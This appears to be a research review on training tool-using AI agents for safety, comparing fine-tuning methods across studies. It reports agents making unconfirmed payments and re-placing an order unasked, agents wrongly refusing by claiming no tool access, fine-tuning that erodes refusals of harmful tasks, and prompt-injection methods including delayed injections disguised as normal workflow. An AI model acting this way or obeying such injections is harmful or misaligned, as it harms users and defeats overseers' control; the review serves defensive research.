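| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.47 / 1.08 | 2.17 / 1.81 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.45 / 1.19 | 2.32 / 1.89 |
| Phi-4 | 1.74 / 1.28 | 2.69 / 2.16 |
| GPT-5 | 2.62 / 2.28 | 2.49 / 2.66 |

Plaut therefore trained the four open-weight models for safety first. He ran 27 models on all 144 tasks and paired runs of the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2 points, with the less safe run as the rejected output. He built helpfulness pairs the same way. He then trained models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on pairs chosen by the average of the two scores. Each model trained on half the tasks and was tested on the other half, with a different evaluator from the one that scored its training data.

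To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}_{S,H} - \text{Safety}_{H}}{\text{Safety}_{S} - \text{Safety}_{H}}$$

The subscript $S$ stands for safety training alone, $H$ for helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training. If a model scored 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.26 after both, its persistence would be 0.84.

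The average persistence was 0.84 at both training strengths Plaut tried, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. The order of the stages made little difference to which goal prevailed. When safety training came second, it erased almost all the earlier gain in helpfulness, leaving an average of 11% at one strength and 4% at the other.

Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation ($R^2=0.77$). Training on both goals at once still produced a result near the same line. Yet GPT-5's scores show that a model can do well on both, and the training data included runs from such models. Plaut suggests that the combined training may have fallen short because it had too little data. The combined sets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while each of the others had more than 10,000.

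Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would also make safety appear to persist. The original models were already fairly helpful and quick to act, so they may have had little left to learn from it. The result also comes from one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models.

### Why harmless training can still make agents more dangerous

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that later training can seriously weaken a model's safety. They used supervised fine-tuning on only harmless examples to teach models to navigate websites or write code, then gave them harmful tasks, such as spreading misinformation or deleting critical system files. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. The team trained the two commercial models only on code.

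| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |
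| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it had become more willing. Qwen2.5 completed four times as many harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, even though it refused slightly more often. Before fine-tuning, it probably failed at most of them, just as it failed at nearly all harmless web tasks. This "security by incompetence" also occurs with prompt injection.

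Llama became more willing to carry out harmful web tasks, as its refusals fell by three-quarters. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the paper gives different figures elsewhere, with the fine-tuned Llama completing 76.2% of these tasks and refusing none.

The first few words of the response help explain why Llama refused less often after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, all of its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training examples always began by carrying out the task, so fine-tuning made Llama much more likely to begin that way. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The team therefore developed a method to search for openings that preserve more of the agent's usefulness. On average, the method raised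 refusals of harmful web tasks by 68.3 percentage points and lowered success on harmless ones by 1.8 points.

These results are compatible with Plaut's because the two studies measured different kinds of safety. Hahm and colleagues tested whether an agent refuses a harmful request, while Plaut mostly tested whether it handles a legitimate one carefully. An agent can learn to ask for the dose when a request omits it and still agree to spread misinformation.

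The training also differed. Plaut's models had just learned to be careful in the same environment where they later trained for helpfulness. The models in the other study had only their developers' general safety training, which may have covered few tasks of this kind. Their later training used only examples of carrying out a task, and it neither compared better and worse runs nor included anything to preserve refusals.

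It is not clear which of these differences matters most. One test would be to give Plaut's safety-trained agents the web-navigation examples that Hahm and colleagues used and see whether the agents still ask before acting.

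## What does it cost in useful ability, and would good examples alone do as well?

Penalised training nearly always comes with extra good examples, so either could be the reason an agent behaves better afterwards. Telling them apart requires a control, a copy of the same agent that gets the good examples without the penalty. Kovalenko and Redchych ran this comparison for tool calls in October 2026. All three penalties they tried lowered the agent's success with unfamiliar tools by 12 to 21 percentage points. One of them, DPO, also made the agent much less likely to spend money or cancel an order without asking.

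### Four copies of one agent

The researchers built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool is labelled with its effect, such as only looking something up, making a change the user can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because other people will have read it.

A program replays each run and checks it against three safety rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible call, must not repeat an action if doing so would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it. A run counts as a success only if it follows all three rules, reaches the user's goal and changes nothing else, so the success rate already includes safety.

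Kovalenko and Redchych first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 good examples. Its success rate rose from 52.6% to 99.2% on the kinds of office task in the training data. On a harder set, which adds irrelevant tools and eight new kinds of request, it rose from 51.7% to 81.5%. In an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training, it rose from 74.4% to 82.6%.

They then trained four copies of the resulting adapter for 300 more steps each. The control used only good examples. For the other three, half of the batches came from the same examples and half from 7,580 pairs, to which they applied unlikelihood, NPO or DPO. The pairs cover 18 kinds of mistake, including sending an email without asking, guessing a missing detail and repeating an action. A program produced most of the rejected turns by altering correct ones or picking out unnecessary calls from wasteful runs.

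All four copies had the same starting weights, learning rate, number of steps and amount of good data, so differences between them should come from the penalty. The extra steps on good examples alone had no measurable effect, since the control's scores stayed close to those of the adapter it started from.

The control does not quite match the penalised copies, because they also trained on the preferred turns in the pairs, whose mix may differ from that of the control's examples. A stricter control would have trained on those same preferred turns and ignored the rejected ones.

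### What changed

| Measure | Control | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks completed | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Harder office tasks completed | 81.3% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Shopping tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Correctly declined when no tool fitted | 77.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 shopping tasks | 24 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
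| Shopping runs that changed something unrelated | 5.9% | 20.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Safety violations per harder office task | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The penalties did not visibly reduce success on familiar tasks. On the harder office tasks, success fell by 3.5 points under unlikelihood, 3.9 under NPO and 2.6 under DPO. It fell much further in the shop, by 20.8, 12.4 and 16.6 points respectively, which left all three agents below the 74.4% that Qwen3-4B achieved before any fine-tuning.

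The penalties also failed to fix some of the mistakes they targeted. When a user asks for a meeting with someone whose first name matches two contacts, the agent should ask which one the user means. In one kind of rejected turn, the agent guessed instead of asking, but none of the four agents ever asked. Lowering the probability of a guess evidently did not teach the agent to ask.

The figures for declining requests come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. In 240 of its requests, none of the offered functions is suitable, so the agent should make no call. The control correctly declined 186 of these and the NPO agent only 140. Kovalenko and Redchych found a similar error in their fine-tuned model, which called a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

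Under unlikelihood training, most of this decline came from pairs in which the rejected turn was a stock refusal, such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that", and the preferred turn was a tool call. The unlikelihood agent declined correctly 74.2% of the time when the researchers removed these pairs, and 36.2% of the time when they trained it on these pairs alone.

Training on the refusal pairs alone also raised shopping success to 87.8%, 4.0 points above the control. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that no such objective beat good examples on any held-out set. But the gain is weak evidence for the method, because the agent had become prone to calling a tool for almost anything, and all but one kind of shopping task require a call. Part of the effect may also come from the preferred turns, all of which are tool calls.

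### Good actions that look like bad ones

The large losses in the shop came mainly from the 17 kinds of pair other than the refusal pairs. Without the refusal pairs, unlikelihood training still lowered performance there by 17.7 points. The losses were concentrated where a good action in the shop resembled a penalised action in the office.

In the office, for example, the agent can mark five tasks as complete with five calls or with one batch call. The batch call is more efficient, so the researchers used the five separate calls as a rejected output. On shopping tasks that ask for several items in the cart, the control completed 96% and the unlikelihood agent 30%. The penalty was meant to discourage a slightly inefficient method, but it damaged the agent's ability to complete tasks that require several actions.

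Something similar happened when a user wanted a product that was not in the catalogue. The agent should say so, and the control did in 72% of cases, compared with 28% for unlikelihood and 46% for NPO. Some rejected turns in the training data were answers the agent gave without looking anything up. A correct report that a product isn't in the catalogue may have resembled those answers too closely, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

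A rejected example shows the model a bad action but doesn't show which features make it bad. For the mailbox assistant, a penalty on sending a message to an attacker could teach it to avoid emailing unknown addresses, following requests that appear in emails, or using `send_email` at all. Only the second is close to what the developer wants. Preferred examples that use the same tool properly can rule out the third, but the developer has to foresee the confusion, which is difficult with unfamiliar tools.

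### Did the penalties add nothing?

The paper concludes that the penalties "add nothing" over good examples alone. This is fair for task success. The result is also strong, because a run that breaks a safety rule counts as failed, so any gain in safety should have raised the success rates.

The conclusion goes too far on safety. With DPO, the agent made 5 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop, down from 24, and broke no safety rule in the harder office tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych call DPO the most careful variant. But the agent also completed about 91 fewer of the 547 shopping tasks. That trade is worthwhile only if one unconfirmed action does at least as much harm as about five completed tasks do good. It probably isn't worthwhile for a refund that a user can sort out by phone, but it could be for a large payment.

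The original Qwen3-4B would have been a better option for a developer, though. It made only 7 unconfirmed calls in the shop and completed about 40 more tasks than the DPO agent. Fine-tuning on good examples had made the model less likely to ask before acting, and DPO reversed this with a large loss of useful ability.

The reductions under the other two objectives are less convincing. The drop from 24 to 16 is small enough to be chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons. When the researchers repeated NPO with a different random seed, the agent made 53 unconfirmed calls. Unlikelihood made the agent less safe in other ways. The agent committed about 33 violations in the 775 harder office tasks, compared with about 3 for the control, and changed something unrelated in a fifth of the shopping tasks.

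The losses in ability under unlikelihood training replicated better. With a second seed, it again lowered scores by 3.5 points on the harder office tasks and 16.8 points in the shop. The researchers did not repeat DPO, so the evidence for both its caution and its loss of ability comes from one training run.

### A first round that looked fine

The penalised agents completed between 36.6% and 78.6% of the harder office tasks, compared with 82.6% for their control. In the shop, they completed between 15.9% and 65.1%, compared with 80.3% for the control. These results come from the second attempt. In the first, the errors in the penalty's token span, scaling and reference model left many tool calls unclosed, even though the training curves looked fine.

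Correcting the coding errors removed most of the drop in performance on the harder office tasks, so similar errors could explain some of the damage that people attribute to penalised training. All the penalised agents used the same penalty weight and learning rate, so further tuning might reduce the remaining drop.

The study is also an unreviewed preprint, and it compared the objectives on only one model, with four billion parameters. Programs generated the rejected turns, which were not the fine-tuned agent's own mistakes. The agent already gave many of them a low probability, so penalising those turns could change little. The simulated user confirms every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong record, so an agent can follow the confirmation rule and still do harm.

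No tool output in the study contained an attack either. Rejected outputs did seem to help against prompt injection, since SecAlign resisted optimised attacks much better than StruQ, which learned from good examples only. In an injection attack, the specific wrong action is to follow the injected instruction, and the right one is to do what the user asked. Carelessness with irreversible actions takes more varied forms, so a penalty may be less suited to it.

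### Good examples have side effects too

If penalties reduce useful ability so much, a developer might prefer to write more good examples. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried this, adding 1,500 near misses to restore the agent's ability to decline. In these examples, the offered tools are on the right topic but can't do the job, and the correct response is to say so. The rate of correct declining rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, about the level of the original model.

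But the agent also became much more careless with unfamiliar tools. In the shop, unconfirmed irreversible calls rose from 24 to 64, and shopping success fell from 82.6% to 73.9%. The researchers suggest that the examples taught the agent to distinguish more sharply between calling a tool and declining, but made it less likely to ask for confirmation before a call.

In another version, each tool's description stated its effect, and the office tools had varying names. This was meant to teach the model to confirm based on a tool's effect instead of its name. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

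Every version trained on good examples alone made at least 19 unconfirmed calls. When asked to buy something, two of these agents paid without asking for confirmation in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. In one case, the agent placed the order again after the user complained about the wording of its answer.

Good examples taught the behaviour they showed, but like the penalties, they also changed other behaviour. The evidence from EffectWorld favours good examples for ability and possibly DPO for caution. It doesn't show that either method can make an agent reliably ask before it acts with tools it has never seen.

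### Learning from failures without penalising them

Failures can be useful in training even if no loss lowers their probability. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from successful agent runs and plant malicious instructions in the tool outputs. At each step they sample three actions from the agent they want to train, some of which follow the planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a short rationale that restates the user's goal, identifies the injection and explains why the correct action is better than the sampled ones.

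The agent learns by supervised fine-tuning on this reasoning followed by the correct action. Its failures appear only as discussion within the reasoning. For the mailbox assistant, the training text might include an explanation that calling `send_email` would leak information to a stranger, followed by the summary.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, before and after training.

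| Model | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 1.3% | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% → 1.1% | 60.8% → 51.6% | 50.5% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% → 0.8% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 49.2% |

Without an attack, the Qwen models lost 7 to 9 points of utility, so the paper's claim that the method preserves utility holds only for Llama. Llama was a poor agent to begin with, so training on 22,339 steps of correct tool use probably taught it skills that the Qwen models already had.

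An adaptive attack gave a clearer picture of what the failures contribute. RL-Hammer trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended model. By the end of the attacker's training, 17.0% of its attacks worked against the full version of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues also trained two simpler versions on the same runs and correct actions:

| Training text for Qwen3-8B | Final attack success |
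|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 60.0% |
| Actions, with reasoning about the goal and the injection | 65.0% |
| Actions, with reasoning that also compares the agent's sampled actions | 17.0% |

The agent became much more resistant to attack when the reasoning in its training examples both pointed out the attack and discussed what the agent might have done wrong. Good actions alone were not enough, and neither was adding reasoning that only pointed out the attack. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful information from failures by reading about them.

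The protection depends on the model writing out its reasoning. When the researchers switched this off, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.3%, close to the untrained model's 17.0%. The trained agent's reasoning was about a fifth shorter on average than the original model's, so it takes no extra computation to run.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Meta-SecAlign on Llama. The RL-Hammer attack ended with a success rate above 60% against Meta-SecAlign and below 20% against their own model. However, Meta-SecAlign was trained on single text exchanges, while their model was trained on thousands of attacked agent runs, so the comparison doesn't test DPO against training on good examples.

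### When a corrected failure comes with a penalty

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also turns successful attacks into good examples, but combines the two approaches. Its training alternates between an attacker and a defender. A search program looks for injections that still work against the current agent, and gives priority to those that take effect several steps after the agent reads them.

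Existing defences are weak against such delayed attacks. The researchers rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the harmful request looked like part of a normal workflow, without changing the attacker's goals. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%.

The defender is first trained with supervised fine-tuning on data that includes corrected versions of runs in which an attack succeeded. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that scores each step for safety and for progress on the user's task. Refusing an attack adds 2 points and obeying it subtracts 8. Advancing the task adds 1.2 points, making no progress subtracts 0.15, and wasting a step subtracts 2.5. Formatting errors carry a small penalty.

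The 8-point penalty looks dominant, but the next calculation removes much of its weight. Training rescales each part of the reward separately within a group of sampled responses, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a group contains these four responses:

| Response | Raw reward | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the attack and advances the task | 3.2 | 2 |
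| Refuses the attack but makes no progress | 1.85 | 0 |
| Obeys the attack and advances the task | −6.8 | 0 |
| Obeys the attack and makes no progress | −8.15 | −2 |

After rescaling, a response that obeys the attack but advances the task scores the same as one that refuses the attack and makes no progress. The method therefore gives usefulness more weight than it has in the raw numbers. This protects against an agent that does nothing, but in a group like this one, training does not favour the safe response over the harmful one.

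Yang and colleagues report that attack success fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. Utility was 77.9% without an attack and 83.1% under attack, compared with 60.2% under attack for the strongest other defence. An agent would normally do worse under attack, so the two utility figures may not cover the same tasks. Because Yang and colleagues penalise harmful responses during reinforcement learning, these results don't isolate the effect of the corrected examples.

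### Copying the undisturbed model

A third approach needs neither failures nor rejected outputs. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, train an agent to behave on injected input as the original model behaves on the clean version. A frozen copy of the model invents small tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for the tool outputs. The model in training then reads each run with or without the injections, and learns to reproduce the frozen copy's probabilities for every token of the clean solution:

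$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the frozen model's next-token distribution given the clean text, and $h'_i$ is the text that the model being trained sees. SecOPD also uses the clean input as a guide, but it scores answers that the model being trained writes.

The difference from ordinary fine-tuning is easiest to see in how each method changes the logits. Suppose the mailbox assistant is about to reply to the injected email, and each possible start to the reply is a single token.

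| Start of the reply | Frozen model, clean email | Model in training, injected email | Push from matching | Push from SFT on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.95 | 0.65 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Question to the user | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Call to `send_email` | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

Both losses lower the probability of the harmful call, although neither uses a rejected output. SFT keeps shifting probability to the summary until the summary has all of it, so the assistant also stops asking the question that it should sometimes ask. Matching stops when the probabilities equal those of the frozen model.

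Dhouib and colleagues measured how far each training method moved the model's outputs from the original model's on 500 ordinary questions without tools or attacks. After the same short training, the average divergence was 0.044 for SFT, 0.029 for DPO and 0.001 for their method. They note that this doesn't prove that the divergence causes the loss of utility.

On AgentDojo, with fixed attacks, the method lowered attack success on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. Utility fell from 84.5% to 83.5% without an attack and rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, attack success fell from 11.7% to 0.5% and utility did not fall.

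The researchers make no claim about adaptive attacks. They tried PISmith, but in most cases its attacker never had a successful attempt to learn from, and they point out that an attack that fails to train is not evidence of a strong defence.

### The same data, with and without rejected outputs

Dhouib and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between good examples and rejected outputs for prompt injection. They trained Gemma on the same conversations from a public tool-use dataset, with the same injections in the same places, and varied the training objective. They then repeated DPO and their own objective on the tasks Gemma had generated. The table gives averages over three training runs. In the AgentDyn benchmark, some third-party instructions are legitimate and the agent has to follow them.

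| Data | Objective | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No training | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Public | SFT | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Public | DPO | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Public | Matching | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-generated | Matching | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

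On AgentDyn, training on good examples alone (SFT) reduced useful ability the most. It stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent could then complete only 17.5% of the tasks. This seems to contradict EffectWorld, where the agent trained only on good examples completed the most tasks.

The source of the good outputs may explain the difference. The SFT version imitated fixed responses, apparently those in the public dataset, whereas DPO's preferred responses came from Gemma itself, so the two versions differ in more than the use of rejected outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on Gemma's own clean responses would separate the two explanations, but the table has no such version. This kind of training worked fairly well in FATE, where imitating the agent's own repairs accounted for most of the improvement. The source may also matter in EffectWorld, where the control continued training on examples the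 agent had already learned.

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice between DPO and matching. With self-generated tasks, attacks succeeded equally often under both objectives. Matching scored 1.3 points higher on utility on AgentDojo and 4.4 points higher on AgentDyn, but AgentDyn scores varied by several points between training runs.

The self-generated tasks helped mostly because many of them can be finished only by acting on legitimate guidance in a tool's output, such as an error message that names the right record. When the researchers stopped asking for such tasks, utility fell to about the level reached with the public data. Penalising rejected outputs therefore need not reduce utility much if the training data also shows when the agent should do what a tool output suggests.

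### What a study should measure

Besides unsafe actions, a study of penalised training should report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, how often it calls tools, how often it wrongly refuses, and how well it handles tools absent from training. A matched control is just as important, because without one nobody can tell whether the penalty caused a change.

The ordinary tasks should include some that require the agent to act on what it reads, because a benchmark without them would miss any loss of that ability. In one test by Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool then emails a verification code. The original Gemma reads the code and finishes the job. A version trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe stops and asks the user for the code, although it has access to the mailbox. The researchers present seven such tasks for Gemma, and this version left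 four unfinished. They chose the tasks as illustrations, so the share is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Tests of useful ability should also include tasks that don't involve tools. When the researchers doubled the length of Meta-SecAlign-style training on Nemotron, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short Python problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, which no agent benchmark would have shown.

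Counting tool calls shows when an agent has become safe by doing nothing, as Mistral-Nemo did after training on its own outputs. Training on good examples can also make an agent inactive. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B partly on tasks it had to decline because the necessary tool was missing. In the shop, its average number of calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01. It broke no safety rules, but it completed 17.4% of the tasks, half as many as before.

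Wrongful refusals need a separate test, because a high success rate on familiar tasks can hide them. The first version of the EffectWorld agent completed 99.4% of the familiar office tasks, but it made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests from the public leaderboard, all of which needed one. In 255 of those 374 cases, it claimed to have no access to the tool it had just been given. A small number of stock refusals in the public training data caused this, and removing them solved most of the problem. The test should also include requests that no tool can handle, since otherwise an agent that always calls a tool would get a perfect score.

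The test with unseen tools is the hardest of these checks to pass. After fine-tuning on good examples, Qwen3-1.7B and Falcon3-3B each completed 99.0% of the familiar office tasks, but they completed 53.6% and 35.4%, respectively, of the shop tasks, where the tools were new to them.
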